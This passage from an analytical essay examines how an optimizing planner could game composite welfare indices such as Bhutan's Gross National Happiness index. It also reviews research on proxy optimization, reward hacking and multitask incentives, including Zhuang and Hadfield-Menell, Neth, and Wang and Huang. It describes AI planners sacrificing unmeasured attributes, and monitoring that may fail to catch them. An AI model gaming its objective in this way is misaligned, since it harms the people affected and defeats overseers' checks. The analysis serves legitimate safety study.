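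| Ecology | Wildlife damage; urban problems; responsibility for the environment; pollution and similar concerns | No crops lost to wild animals |
| Living standards | Income; assets; housing | Two household appliances, five livestock or about five acres of land |

Each domain has a weight of one-ninth, split equally among its indicators in time use and living standards and unequally in the other seven domains. The index's designers set the thresholds using international norms, national standards and consultation. Ura, who leads the work, gives as examples eight hours of sleep and an income of 1.5 times the poverty line.

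The calculation adapts a method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed for measuring poverty. Their method counts how many deprivations each person has and classifies people as poor if the weighted count is high enough. Bhutan's version adds up the weights of all the indicators in which a person has enough. Anyone who reaches 66% counts as happy, and the report calls everyone else "not-yet-happy". The formula is

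GNH = 1 − (share of people not yet happy × their average shortfall)

where a person's shortfall is the weighted share of indicators in which they don't have enough. In 2022, 51.9% of people were not yet happy and lacked sufficiency in an average of 42.1% of the weighted indicators. The index was therefore 1 − 0.519 × 0.421, or 0.781.

A happy person contributes a full 1 to the index, whatever they still lack. Foster defends this in his foreword to the 2022 report by arguing that people differ in their preferences and circumstances and don't need everything to be happy. For example, a farmer who can't read may have a very good life.

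### A village of ten

An example village has ten people, each of whom has either enough of everything in a domain or enough of nothing in it. A villager then counts as happy with enough in at least six of the nine domains. Four villagers are happy, with nine, seven, six and six domains. The other six have five, five, five, four, three and two, which is 24 of a possible 54, so their average shortfall is 30/54. The index subtracts the share of villagers who are not happy, multiplied by this shortfall, from 1, which gives 1 − 0.6 × 30/54 = 0.667.

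A planner now looks for ways to raise it.

| Action | New index | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Give one domain to each of the three people who have five | 0.800 | +0.133 |
| Give three domains to the person who has two | 0.700 | +0.033 |
| Give three domains to a person who has six | 0.667 | 0 |
| Take three domains from the person who has nine | 0.667 | 0 |
| Take one domain from each of the three worst-off people and give one to a person who has five | 0.678 | +0.011 |

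Ura, Alkire and colleagues (2012) write in *A Short Guide to Gross National Happiness Index* that the formula gives governments a greater incentive to help people who are not yet happy. It does, because giving more to a happy person doesn't raise the score, but the incentive is strongest for helping people just below the happiness threshold. Moving someone from five domains to six raises the score four times as much as moving someone from two to three. The planner can even raise the score by taking from the three worst-off people to push one other person over the threshold.

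The effect is stronger with the actual 33 indicators, which have an average weight of 3%. If a person with sufficiency in 65% of the weighted indicators reaches sufficiency in one more, their contribution to the index rises by 35 points, compared with three points for someone starting at 40%.

### What the surveys found

The index rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.756 in 2015 and 0.781 in 2022. The share of people who counted as happy rose from 40.9% to 43.4% and then 48.1%. Between 2010 and 2022, the share who were "unhappy", scoring below 50%, fell from 10.4% to 6.4%, and the share who were "deeply happy", scoring at least 77%, rose from 8.3% to 9.5%. So there is no sign that Bhutan has neglected the worst off to move others over the happiness threshold.

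The Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023) attributes the latest rise mainly to better housing, incomes, schooling, services and literacy, along with more positive emotions. But according to MPPN, a network of officials and researchers who work on measuring poverty, the share of people with enough healthy days fell by 11.5% between 2015 and 2022, political participation by 11.4%, and the indicator for traditional etiquette by 12.2%. The pandemic may explain some of this. Because the total still rose, anyone who looked only at the headline number would have missed the drop in political participation.

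Income has a limited effect on Bhutan's index, as its designers intended. Among the richest fifth of Bhutanese, 42% were not yet happy. A planner could raise the HDI by making one person in a hundred very rich, but in Bhutan's index that person's income stops counting soon after it passes the poverty line, and it can't make up for anyone else's lack of sleep. These limits make the index a better target than the HDI or the Better Life Index for a planner that searches for extremes.

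### How a planner could reach a perfect score

On average, people in the 2022 survey had enough in about 65% of the weighted indicators. The index would reach its maximum of 1 if every person had enough in exactly 66%. A planner could raise the index from 0.781 to 1 by increasing the average by about one percentage point, provided it could shift sufficiency from people above the 66% line to people below it. Much of that redistribution might be welcome, but it would be odd to call the result universal happiness.

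The index could also reach 1 in a country where nobody had sufficiency in psychological wellbeing, good governance or community vitality, because six complete domains are enough for a person to pass. Foster justified the 66% threshold by arguing that different people can do without different things. In a free society people mostly choose for themselves what to give up, but a planner would choose for them, and would probably pick the three domains that take the most resources to provide.

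The very worst off would have little protection. In 2022, 45.5% of the population scored between 50% and 66%, with an average of 59.7%, so most of them were not far from the 66% threshold. If a planner brought all of them over it, the index would rise to 0.936 even if the lowest group, 6.4% of the population or about 37,000 people, lost sufficiency in every indicator.

Thresholds also hide how bad a shortfall is. Someone who works nine hours a day has already failed the work indicator, so making them work fourteen doesn't lower the planner's score. Neither does cutting a person's sleep from seven hours to four. Some versions of Alkire and Foster's method measure the depth of each shortfall, but they need data on a proper numerical scale, and many of Bhutan's indicators are answers such as "good" or "very good". The planner also still pushes the total as high as it can, because a threshold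 inside the index doesn't make it stop at a good enough plan.

The weights within domains matter as well. The fundamental rights indicator covers seven rights, including free speech, voting and freedom from discrimination, but counts for only one-tenth of its domain, or 1.1% of the total. A planner could abolish all seven and make up the loss several times over by compelling everyone to attend one local meeting and six days of festivals, volunteer for three days and give away a tenth of their income each year. This would earn up to 11.1% if people reported it all as participation and donation and said they planned to vote, even though Bhutan's designers obviously intended festival attendance to be voluntary.

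Anything missing from the list of indicators is unprotected, even if a domain's name suggests otherwise. Farmers meet the sufficiency threshold for wildlife damage if animals haven't harmed their crops or forced them to leave land uncultivated. The other ecological indicators cover footpaths in towns, people's sense of responsibility for the environment, and concerns such as noise, litter, floods and polluted rivers. None of them counts animals or forests. A planner could therefore improve the ecology score by killing the elephants and wild boar that raid the fields.

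### Changing the answers

Many of the indicators, such as life satisfaction, emotions, mental health, the government's performance and the strength of community ties, depend on how people feel about their lives or what they think of their surroundings. By a rough count, these carry about a quarter of the total weight. The designers gave some of the most subjective ones less weight, but life satisfaction still counts for as much as income.

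A planner could change these answers without improving anything else. Amartya Sen often warned that people who have long been poor or oppressed learn to want little, and may then report being fairly content. A government could produce the same effect by keeping out news of how people live elsewhere, or by persuading citizens that their hardships are normal. Someone at 59.7%, the average for the group just below the line, could pass it by gaining the 6.7 points that life satisfaction, positive emotions and the rating of the government add together. The Better Life Index has a similar weakness, but only in one topic, life satisfaction.

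Some of these changes may be genuine. Bhutan's index lists contentment and calmness among its positive emotions, in keeping with a Buddhist tradition that treats wanting less as part of living well. A monk and a resigned labourer may give the same answers for different reasons, and a planner couldn't use the survey to tell them apart. Dropping the subjective questions would be worse than keeping them, since a planner could then make people miserable without affecting the score.

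Objective indicators offer some check on the subjective ones. If people say that services are excellent but have to walk two hours to the nearest clinic, their praise is suspect. In Bhutan, however, both answers come from the same interview, so fear of the interviewer or pressure from local officials could distort all 33 indicators at once. The OECD combines surveys of people's feelings with school tests and homicide counts, so a planner would have to corrupt more separate sources.

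## Proofs that optimizing some attributes sacrifices the rest

A planner could take away people's choices without lowering the HDI, their religious freedom without lowering the Better Life Index, and their elephants without lowering Gross National Happiness. AI safety researchers have proved results that cast doubt on whether a better list of indicators would fix all three problems, because the results cover any list that omits something people care about and almost any formula for combining the items on it.

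The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known informal version of this argument. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables describing the world "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

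A planner that optimizes some variables often, but not always, pushes the omitted ones to extreme values. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this outcome certain when the objective is linear and the possible states form a convex region with flat sides. It cites the fundamental theorem of linear programming, but that theorem guarantees only that some corner of the region is among the best points, and other points may be just as good. If a planner maximizes income and quiet nights have no effect on income, every level of quiet gives the same score, so the planner has no reason to change it.

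### The model

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show that optimizing some attributes can sacrifice the rest because they all draw on a shared resource. In their model, a human can change the world only through a powerful robot and can't tell it everything that matters. The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute.

| Part of the model | Assumption | In the river basin |
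|---|---|---|
| True utility, U(s) | Continuous, and rises whenever any attribute rises | How good life in the basin is, all things considered |
| Resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0 | C is continuous and rises with every attribute | More of anything uses up money, land or working hours |
| Lower bounds | Attribute i can't fall below a level bᵢ | Free time can't fall below zero hours |
| Proxy | Depends on only J attributes, with J less than L, and rises with each of them | The total score from the thirty forecasts |

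The robot starts from the present state and moves the world along a continuous path. Every state on the path must satisfy the constraint, and the path must take the proxy as high as the constraint allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot searches, so their results don't depend on which algorithm it uses.

The assumptions about the proxy are also loose. Any weighted average with positive weights satisfies them, as does a geometric mean of positive numbers. The HDI satisfies them while its components are below their caps. Bhutan's index doesn't, because a planner that had brought everyone over its thresholds couldn't raise the index further by sacrificing anything else.

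### Why omitted attributes fall to the floor

If a robot's path settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state (Theorem 1).

Suppose the basin has reached its final state and people still have some free time, which the proxy omits. The planner could cut free time slightly, and this would free some of the shared resource, since every attribute uses it. Because resource use changes smoothly, the planner could use what it freed to slightly increase something the proxy measures, such as income. This would raise the score, so the earlier state didn't have the highest possible score and the planner wouldn't have stopped there. The same argument applies to any omitted attribute that is above its floor.

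This proof holds no matter how many attributes the proxy includes. A planner that maximizes 3,000 of 3,001 attributes still drives the omitted one to its minimum. Changing the aggregation rule doesn't protect the omitted attribute either. A geometric mean can keep a planner from trading away health for income, but only if health is in the formula.

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the proof requires only that the proxy rise with whatever it measures, whether or not people value those things. The proof doesn't use true utility. A planner scored on the number of clinic visits would sacrifice everything else to produce visits, even though nobody wants visits for their own sake.

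For the same reason, Theorem 1 alone doesn't show that anyone is worse off. Some attributes can fall to their minimum without doing harm. If a plan doubles incomes in a poor basin and leaves it with no brass bands, most people there would probably accept it.

### When the harm has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. For every level of true utility u, however low, there is a set of all the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds for now. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require each such set to be *compact*, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Moving far enough in any direction then either exceeds the resource or takes true utility below u.

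By the theorem, the set is compact for every u if and only if the following condition holds. For every u, every proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every attribute it omits, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's lower bound is below it, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true utility to u or lower.

Compactness leads to disaster because it guarantees that, among the states with a true utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the planner can lower the omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise a measured one, provided the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. The new state scores higher than every state with a true utility of at least u, so a planner that keeps raising its score must end up with a true utility below u. Conversely, if the set isn't compact, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy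 that a robot can raise as far as possible while true utility keeps returning to u or higher.

Neth gives a simple case in which compactness fails and the safety of optimizing one attribute depends on which one it is. The sum of two attributes, x and y, can't exceed 5, and true utility is x + 2y. Giving up one unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility as was lost, so a planner that maximizes y alone also maximizes true utility. But a planner that maximized x alone would do unlimited harm if y had no floor, because each unit of x gained would add one unit of utility and take away two.

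Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give three conditions that together guarantee it, in their Proposition 1. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

or the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on attribute i. Under the first condition, sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and eventually shrinks towards zero. This is the familiar idea of diminishing returns, since a valley's first clinic does more good than its hundredth. The second condition is that both U and C are sums with a separate term for each attribute, so that more schooling never makes health more valuable or cheaper to provide. The third keeps the cost of one more unit of any attribute above some fixed positive amount, which means that cutting an attribute always frees a worthwhile quantity of resource.

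Diminishing returns are realistic for most public spending. Separate terms are not, because schooling plainly does affect health.

Some reviewers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS found the paper's theorems close to obvious. One restated Theorem 2 roughly as the claim that going arbitrarily far must ruin things unless one can go arbitrarily far without ruining them, and thought the result depended heavily on the assumption that utility and cost rise with every attribute. That criticism is fair, but the simplicity of the proofs also makes the model useful, because the disagreement comes down to whether a real country satisfies the assumptions.

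### Four attributes of a news feed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks content for users of an online platform. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The system begins with a random or chronological ranking, which gives high diversity and community well-being.

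The designers optimize revenue and engagement quality because these are easier to measure. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes.

Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each. True utility, the sum of all four, is 16. Each attribute uses resources equal to its square, so the planner has used 80 of its 100 units. Attributes can't fall below zero, since otherwise −3 would use as much as 3. The planner can first spend the spare 20 units on raising revenue and engagement quality to 3.7 each, which brings true utility to 19.5. If it then shifts resources to them equally from diversity and well-being, true utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy, which is the sum of revenue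 and engagement quality, is 10 at that point and can still rise to 14.1. When it reaches 14.1, diversity and well-being are both zero and true utility has fallen to 14.1.

| Attributes maximized | Level of each | Level of each omitted attribute | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | – | 20 |

If the total starts at 16, a planner that maximizes two of the attributes lowers it, while one that maximizes three raises it. Adding indicators works well here because each one keeps another attribute from falling to zero, and a planner that misses only one attribute still achieves 87% of the best possible result. This depends on the floor being zero, where an attribute adds nothing to the total but also subtracts nothing from it.

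### Thirty-four attributes and a deep floor

Now suppose that 34 attributes matter, one more than the number of indicators in Bhutan's index, and that things can go very badly wrong with each of them. True utility is again the sum of the attributes. All of them start at 0, and none can fall below −10. The resource constraint is

exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₃₄) ≤ 34

At the start every term equals 1, so the world is using exactly all of its resource. Each further increase in an attribute takes more of the resource than the last, and each further decrease frees less.

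A planner that maximizes the sum of 33 of the 34 attributes pushes the omitted one to −10. This frees almost one unit of resource, which the planner spreads over the other 33. Each of them rises to the logarithm of 34/33, or about 0.03, for a total gain of 0.985. True utility falls from 0 to about −9.

| Attributes maximized | Level of each | Level of each omitted attribute | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
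| 1 | 3.53 | −10 | −326 |
| 17 | 0.69 | −10 | −158 |
| 30 | 0.13 | −10 | −36 |
| 33 | 0.03 | −10 | −9 |
| 34 | 0 | – | 0 |

Adding indicators still helps a great deal if the total matters. Going from 17 to 33 cuts the loss from 158 to 9. But an attribute left off the list falls just as far with 33 indicators as with one. If that attribute is clean air or the freedom to leave the country, and −10 means having none of it, then a gain of 0.03 in each of the other 33 would hardly make up for the loss to the people affected. Anyone who shares Nussbaum's objection to such trade-offs would reject the total and look at the third column instead.

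A dashboard would give little sign of trouble, because all 33 of its indicators would go up. Most of the damage would also add relatively little to the planner's score. Lowering the last attribute from 0 to −1 yields 0.63 of the 0.985 points gained, while the fall from −1 to −10 yields the other 0.36. The final five units of damage add less than 0.01.

The example is harsh on the planner because the world starts in the best state it can reach, which leaves nothing to improve. A poor river basin probably has a lot of room for improvement. If the resource limit were 68 instead of 34, a planner maximizing 33 attributes would raise true utility from 0 to about 13.9, out of a possible 23.6, even after driving the last attribute to −10. A planner with 17 indicators would still lower true utility to about −146.

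Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions don't distinguish between these cases. The 34-attribute world violates the third condition of Proposition 1, since the cost of one more unit shrinks towards zero as an attribute falls. It is still compact, because no attribute can rise above the logarithm of the resource limit, and so none can fall very far without bringing the total below u. This holds whether the limit is 34 or 68, yet the planner with 33 indicators makes people worse off in one case and better off in the other.

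### Better conditions for harm

Neth objects to compactness on these grounds. In his own example, people care about two features, such as happiness and beauty, which can't fall below zero. True utility is x + y, and the constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

In the best state, x and y are both 3.32. A planner that maximizes only x ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0, for a true utility of 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, but it is too weak to establish that optimizing the proxy makes things worse, because Theorem 2 describes only what would happen if some floor were low enough.

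Compactness is also too strong a condition, since a proxy can surely fail badly even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Compactness fails for any true utility function that has a worst possible value, because every state satisfying the constraint is at least that good, and those states stretch down without limit. Neth gives an example by applying a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, to x + y. The ranking of states and the planner's behaviour stay the same, so the planner still ends up in a corner, far from the best state, but compactness no longer holds.

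He proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. By Theorem 1, a planner maximizing the proxy then never reaches such a state. *Actual Balance*, which is more demanding, holds if some unmentioned feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Since the planner pushes that feature to its floor by Theorem 1, it makes the world worse than it is today.

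Actual Balance gives the right answer in Neth's example. With y at zero, the best anyone can do is 4.25, which is worse than a start of 6 but better than a start of 4. Actual Balance also distinguishes the two versions of the 34-attribute world. With a resource limit of 34, every state with the last attribute at −10 has a total of −9 or less and is therefore worse than the start, whereas with a limit of 68, some of these states are better than the start.

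Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best feasible state and the one the planner reaches, about 2.4 in his example. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap between today's state and the one the planner reaches, which is 1.75 from the better start and −0.25 from the worse one. Ideal loss measures how much people should be willing to give up to find out what they really want and pursue that instead. Actual loss is more relevant to officials deciding whether to approve a plan at all.

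His conditions also assume less about true utility. Compactness makes sense only for a utility function whose numbers measure how much better one state is than another. Actual Balance requires only that people can rank states, and the ranking can have gaps. This partly answers another NeurIPS reviewer, who doubted that a single number could capture human preferences over broad tasks.

Officials could check whether Actual Balance holds without writing down a utility function. They would take something the dashboard omits, imagine it at its worst possible level, and ask whether any achievable improvement in everything else could make up for that. Such improvements may well make up for the loss of quiet nights in a poor basin, but most people would say they could not make up for torture, which the UN's expert group declined to turn into an indicator. One such omission is enough for Actual Balance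 to hold, however many indicators the dashboard has.

But Actual Balance can miss harm from many small omissions. It fails in the news feed that started at 16, even though the planner that maximized revenue and engagement quality did harm there. With diversity at zero, the other three attributes could still add up to 17.3, and the same is true with well-being at zero. With both at zero, the remaining two can reach only 14.1, which is below the starting 16. Under Theorem 1, all the omitted attributes reach their floors together, so to guarantee harm it would be enough to require that every feasible state with all of them at their floors is worse than today.

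This weaker requirement makes it clearer when adding indicators helps. If a dashboard omits twenty things that matter a little, adding ten of them may turn a harmful plan into a good one, but adding indicators won't prevent a harmful plan if the dashboard still omits something people can't do without.

### Measuring everything with the wrong weights

Even if the officials managed to include every attribute, they would still need the right trade-off rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that rise with everything people care about but weigh the attributes differently than people do. A planner optimizing such a proxy always reaches the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. But when the attributes have limits, every point on that frontier, including the one people like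 least, has some proxy of this kind that leads the planner to it.

Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective depends on both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it buys cheaper ingredients, it can serve more people, but the food is worse. Some objectives that increase with both attributes still lead it to serve as many meals as possible, with satisfaction at its minimum.

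Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but acknowledge that this doesn't make them likely. How much a wrong weight matters depends heavily on the shape of the constraint. Suppose two attributes, a and b, can't be negative and can't add up to more than 10. If true utility is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, the planner puts everything into b and gets a true utility of 10 instead of 20, the worst result on the frontier. With straight-line trade-offs like this one, even a small error in the weights can switch the planner from putting everything into one attribute to putting everything into the other.

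Wrong weights are much less dangerous in the 34-attribute world. If the planner gives the last attribute one-hundredth of the weight of the others, that attribute falls to −4.6. It would reach the floor of −10 only if its weight were about one 23,000th of the others'. Each further cut to an attribute frees less of the resource, so even a tiny weight soon makes more cuts unattractive. When returns diminish like this, including an attribute with a badly chosen weight is much better than omitting it.

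The aggregation rule can help too. A geometric mean of meals and satisfaction, both measured from zero, would stop the restaurant's planner from reducing satisfaction to zero.

### How well the premises fit a country

The model assumes that every attribute draws on one shared resource, so lowering any attribute frees some of that resource to raise the score. Money, land and working hours do behave like this, but other attributes fit less well. Torture and censorship cost money, so a planner short of funds has no general reason to introduce them. It would have a reason if they made the plan cheaper in some other way, for instance by frightening families who refuse to leave the site of a reservoir. If an omitted attribute doesn't compete with the score at all, Theorem 1 doesn't apply, and the planner has no reason to damage or protect that attribute.

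This premise is probably more realistic for a stronger planner, which will find more ways to raise the score slightly by using a temple's land, a river's fish or the residents' attention.

The model also assumes that attributes affect one another only through a shared resource. In a real society, many omitted attributes support measured ones. Noise at night disrupts sleep, and poor sleep makes people ill, so a planner scored on healthy life expectancy has some reason to keep nights quiet even if no indicator tracks noise. Even weak links can greatly reduce the loss. If each unit lost from the omitted attribute in the 34-attribute world also lowers each of the other 33 by 0.003, the planner stops lowering the omitted attribute at about −2.3 instead of −10. The links have the same effect as placing a small weight on that attribute.

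This is probably the best argument for breadth that the theorems leave out. Each new indicator may depend on several things that nobody measures, so thirty varied indicators could protect far more than thirty attributes. But the planner would protect an unmeasured attribute only as far as it helps the indicators, so it would keep nights only as quiet as people's health requires.

A strong planner may also break the link between a measured attribute and an unmeasured one, for example by handing out sleeping pills. Neth notes that features which usually go together can stop doing so under optimization pressure, and explains this with Theorem 1, since the planner gains by lowering the unmeasured one. That long lives and free speech go together in today's countries is therefore weak evidence that a planner would preserve both. Whether it would depends on whether it could produce long lives without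 free speech, which some governments have come close to doing.

Low floors can turn a disappointing result into a catastrophe. With a floor of −1 instead of −10, the planner that maximizes 33 attributes would end at −0.4, which is disappointing but not catastrophic. Some real floors are fairly high. In the basin, biology limits how little people can sleep, and a constitution that courts enforce limits how badly officials can treat them. Other floors are as low as possible, since air can become unbreathable and a language can die out.

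Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the floors as fixed, but a more powerful planner can lower them. A twentieth-century police state could not listen to every conversation, so private speech survived under governments that wanted to end it. An AI system that could monitor everyone would remove that limit. Officials who judge how bad things can get from how bad they have been under human planners may therefore be far too optimistic.

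The theorems also assume that the planner has unlimited time, and they describe where it ends up but not how quickly it gets there. In the 34-attribute world, a planner that lost just 0.1 points of score for every unit by which it lowered the last attribute would stop lowering it at about −2.3. Ordinary governments face much larger frictions, such as elections, strikes and inertia. Neth adds that events outside the planner's control may keep omitted features from falling to their minimum values, though he thinks it unwise to count on that.

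Monitoring a system as it runs may offer less protection from an AI planner than it seems to. In the news feed, true utility rose from 16 to 20 before it fell, so people who watched it closely might have stopped the system near the peak. Neth recommends roughly this, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising the proxy can prevent the loss under certain conditions. But the river basin's planner searches before anything is built. It compares millions of complete plans, picks the one with the highest forecast score, and gives the officials a proposal that may already be well past the point where true utility peaks. The officials never see the better plans it passed over, and all thirty forecasts they are shown look good.

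## Theory on incentives and on how much a safe objective must specify

Economists studying pay encountered the problem of omitted attributes long before AI researchers did. An employee has limited attention, so a bonus for one task can draw effort away from another. In the economists' models, unlike in the theorems on omitted attributes, an employer can decide whether to reward what it measures and how strongly.

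### A teacher with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In the model, a worker splits their time between tasks and gets a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured results. The worker cares only about the total time and will put in a certain amount without any bonus.

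Suppose a teacher is happy to work six hours a day, and her disutility from working T hours is (T − 6)²/2. She spends b hours on basic skills, which a test measures perfectly, and c hours on curiosity, which nobody can measure. Pupils need both, so the value of her teaching is 10√(bc).

| Pay | Hours on basic skills | Hours on curiosity | Value minus effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 3 | 3 | 30 |
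| Bonus of 2 per hour on basic skills | 8 | 0 | −2 |
| Bonus of 2 per hour on both, if both were measurable | 4 | 4 | 38 |

The teacher doesn't mind how she divides her six hours when she earns a fixed wage, so she follows the school's request. Even a tiny bonus for test results gives her a reason to spend all her time on the test. Holmström and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is better than any bonus proportional to results in this kind of case, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

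The result needs the unmeasured task to be essential, the worker to do some of it unpaid, and hours to be freely interchangeable between tasks. If the tasks compete less directly, some bonus may be worth paying. With a perfectly accurate test and some effort going into both tasks, the best bonus is

value of a little more measured work − (value of a little more unmeasured work × unmeasured work lost per unit of measured work gained)

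If test preparation and unmeasured work are each worth 10 at the margin, and each extra unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best bonus is 5. If the unmeasured work is worth 25, the formula gives a bonus of −2.5, meaning the school should penalize good test results. But a teacher could respond to the penalty by getting pupils to fail on purpose, so the sensible choice is to offer no bonus.

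In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concludes that an employer may be right not to reward even a perfectly measured activity. This limits his earlier informativeness principle, under which an additional signal is worth using whenever it carries new information about what a worker did. The principle supports redundancy, but it doesn't show that strong rewards for thirty well-measured things are safe when those things compete with something nobody can measure.

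The flat salary is hard to apply to an AI planner because the teacher has some willingness to do the whole job, and a planner that only maximizes a score has none. If officials set every weight to zero, all plans get the same score and the planner has no basis for choosing among them. A closer equivalent to a flat salary would be a system that follows instructions or imitates good officials without maximizing any score.

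Holmström and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and give the other the remaining tasks. A government could likewise let an AI system optimize bus timetables and leave land titles to people. But in the model, the tasks compete only for each worker's attention. In the river basin they also compete for land and money, so a planner in charge of roads alone could still route a road through a temple.

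### Neglect as an equilibrium

AI researchers have borrowed this approach. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield with treating a reward model as an incomplete contract in 2019. Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) adapts the multitask model to AI systems, using five axioms.

| Axiom | What it assumes |
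|---|---|
| Multi-dimensional quality | Work can be good or bad in at least two respects |
| Finite evaluation | The evaluation covers fewer respects than matter |
| Effective optimization | The system shifts its effort in response to the evaluation |
| Finite resources | The system has a limited total of effort to allocate |
| Combinatorial interaction | Pairs of tools create new respects in which work can go wrong |

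Wang and Huang intend these to be axioms that no alignment researcher could deny. The proofs need more than the axioms, though. They assume that effort has diminishing returns and that the system behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of results. If wᵢ is how much dimension i matters to people and rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, the system's own weight on it is

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not

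where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the aims it has taken over from its designers. Proposition 1 states that the system then puts less effort than the ideal into every dimension that the evaluation omits, and that the overall result is worse than the best possible one.

The proof uses the ratio of each of the system's weights to the true weight, which Wang and Huang call the *distortion index*. The ratio equals 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and is higher for every measured one. Because total effort is fixed, the unmeasured dimensions, which have the lowest ratio, must lose some effort to the measured ones.

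Suppose an AI system divides $30 million among clinics, schools and legal aid. All three matter equally (w = 1), and the benefit of each grows with the square root of its budget, so the ideal is $10 million each. The evaluation covers only clinics, with a weight of 3, and schools, with a weight of 1.2, and λ is one half.

| Service | Distortion index | Budget ($ million) | Budget if the evaluation also covers legal aid, with a weight of 1 |
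|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 2.0 | 22.0 | 19.3 |
| Schools | 1.1 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Legal aid | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Legal aid loses most of its money, as the proposition predicts. Adding an indicator for legal aid more than triples its budget and cuts the total loss from 11% to 5% of the best possible value. But part of the extra money comes from schools, which were already underfunded.

The table also shows that Wang and Huang are wrong to state that a measured dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. Schools have an index of 1.1 and still get a third less than they should, because clinics have a much higher index and the budget is fixed. The index does correctly rank the services in this example by how far each departs from its ideal budget.

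Even so, being able to calculate the index in advance is useful. Engineers can work out how sensitive many reward models are to each feature of an answer, which they can't do with a human boss. This is even easier for a composite index, because its formula gives the trade-off rates. The true weights are harder to find, and Wang and Huang suggest getting them from experts or user studies. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) applies a version of the idea with its own formula, in which 1 means no coverage, so honesty gets a distortion of 1 if no test covers it. That makes the library a handy checklist, but the result is true by construction and so doesn't test the theory.

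Proposition 1 is also much weaker than the theorems on omitted attributes. One of its axioms is that the evaluation misses something, and it concludes that the system neglects whatever is missed. Effort in this model can't be negative and quality starts from zero, so the system can give legal aid nothing, but it can't actively harm legal aid or anything else. The total can still be far better than with no system.

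### More tools, more to check

The fifth axiom concerns AI systems that use tools, such as databases, payment systems and programs that send messages. Each tool can fail on its own, and each interacting pair can fail in combination, for example when a system feeds an outdated land register into a correct payment program. If every pair interacts, T tools create T + T(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, which is 55 for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. Three checks per tool would cover about 55% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 6% with 100.

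Proposition 2 generalizes this. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage falls towards zero. Wang and Huang think it nearly always does, because connecting a new tool takes a small, fixed amount of work, while checking it against all the existing tools takes more work with each tool added.

The arithmetic is right, but the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools only because the axiom assumes that every pair of tools interacts. If only one pair in a hundred interacted, 100 tools would create about 150 dimensions, and 300 checks could cover them all. Dimensions also differ in importance, so leaving out 94% of them might miss most of what matters or very little of it.

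Wang and Huang then conclude that the distortion grows as coverage falls. They cite Proposition 1, but it shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete. In their own model, the distortion can shrink as coverage falls. Suppose all dimensions matter equally and benefits again grow with the square root of effort. A system that gives checked dimensions a weight of 2 and unchecked ones 0.5, like clinics and legal aid above, loses 13% of the best possible value with 10 tools, 14% with 100 and only 2.5% with 1,000. The 3,000 checked dimensions with 1,000 tools can't draw much effort away from half a million unchecked ones that also carry some weight. With no checks at all, the system would lose nothing, much like the teacher on a flat salary.

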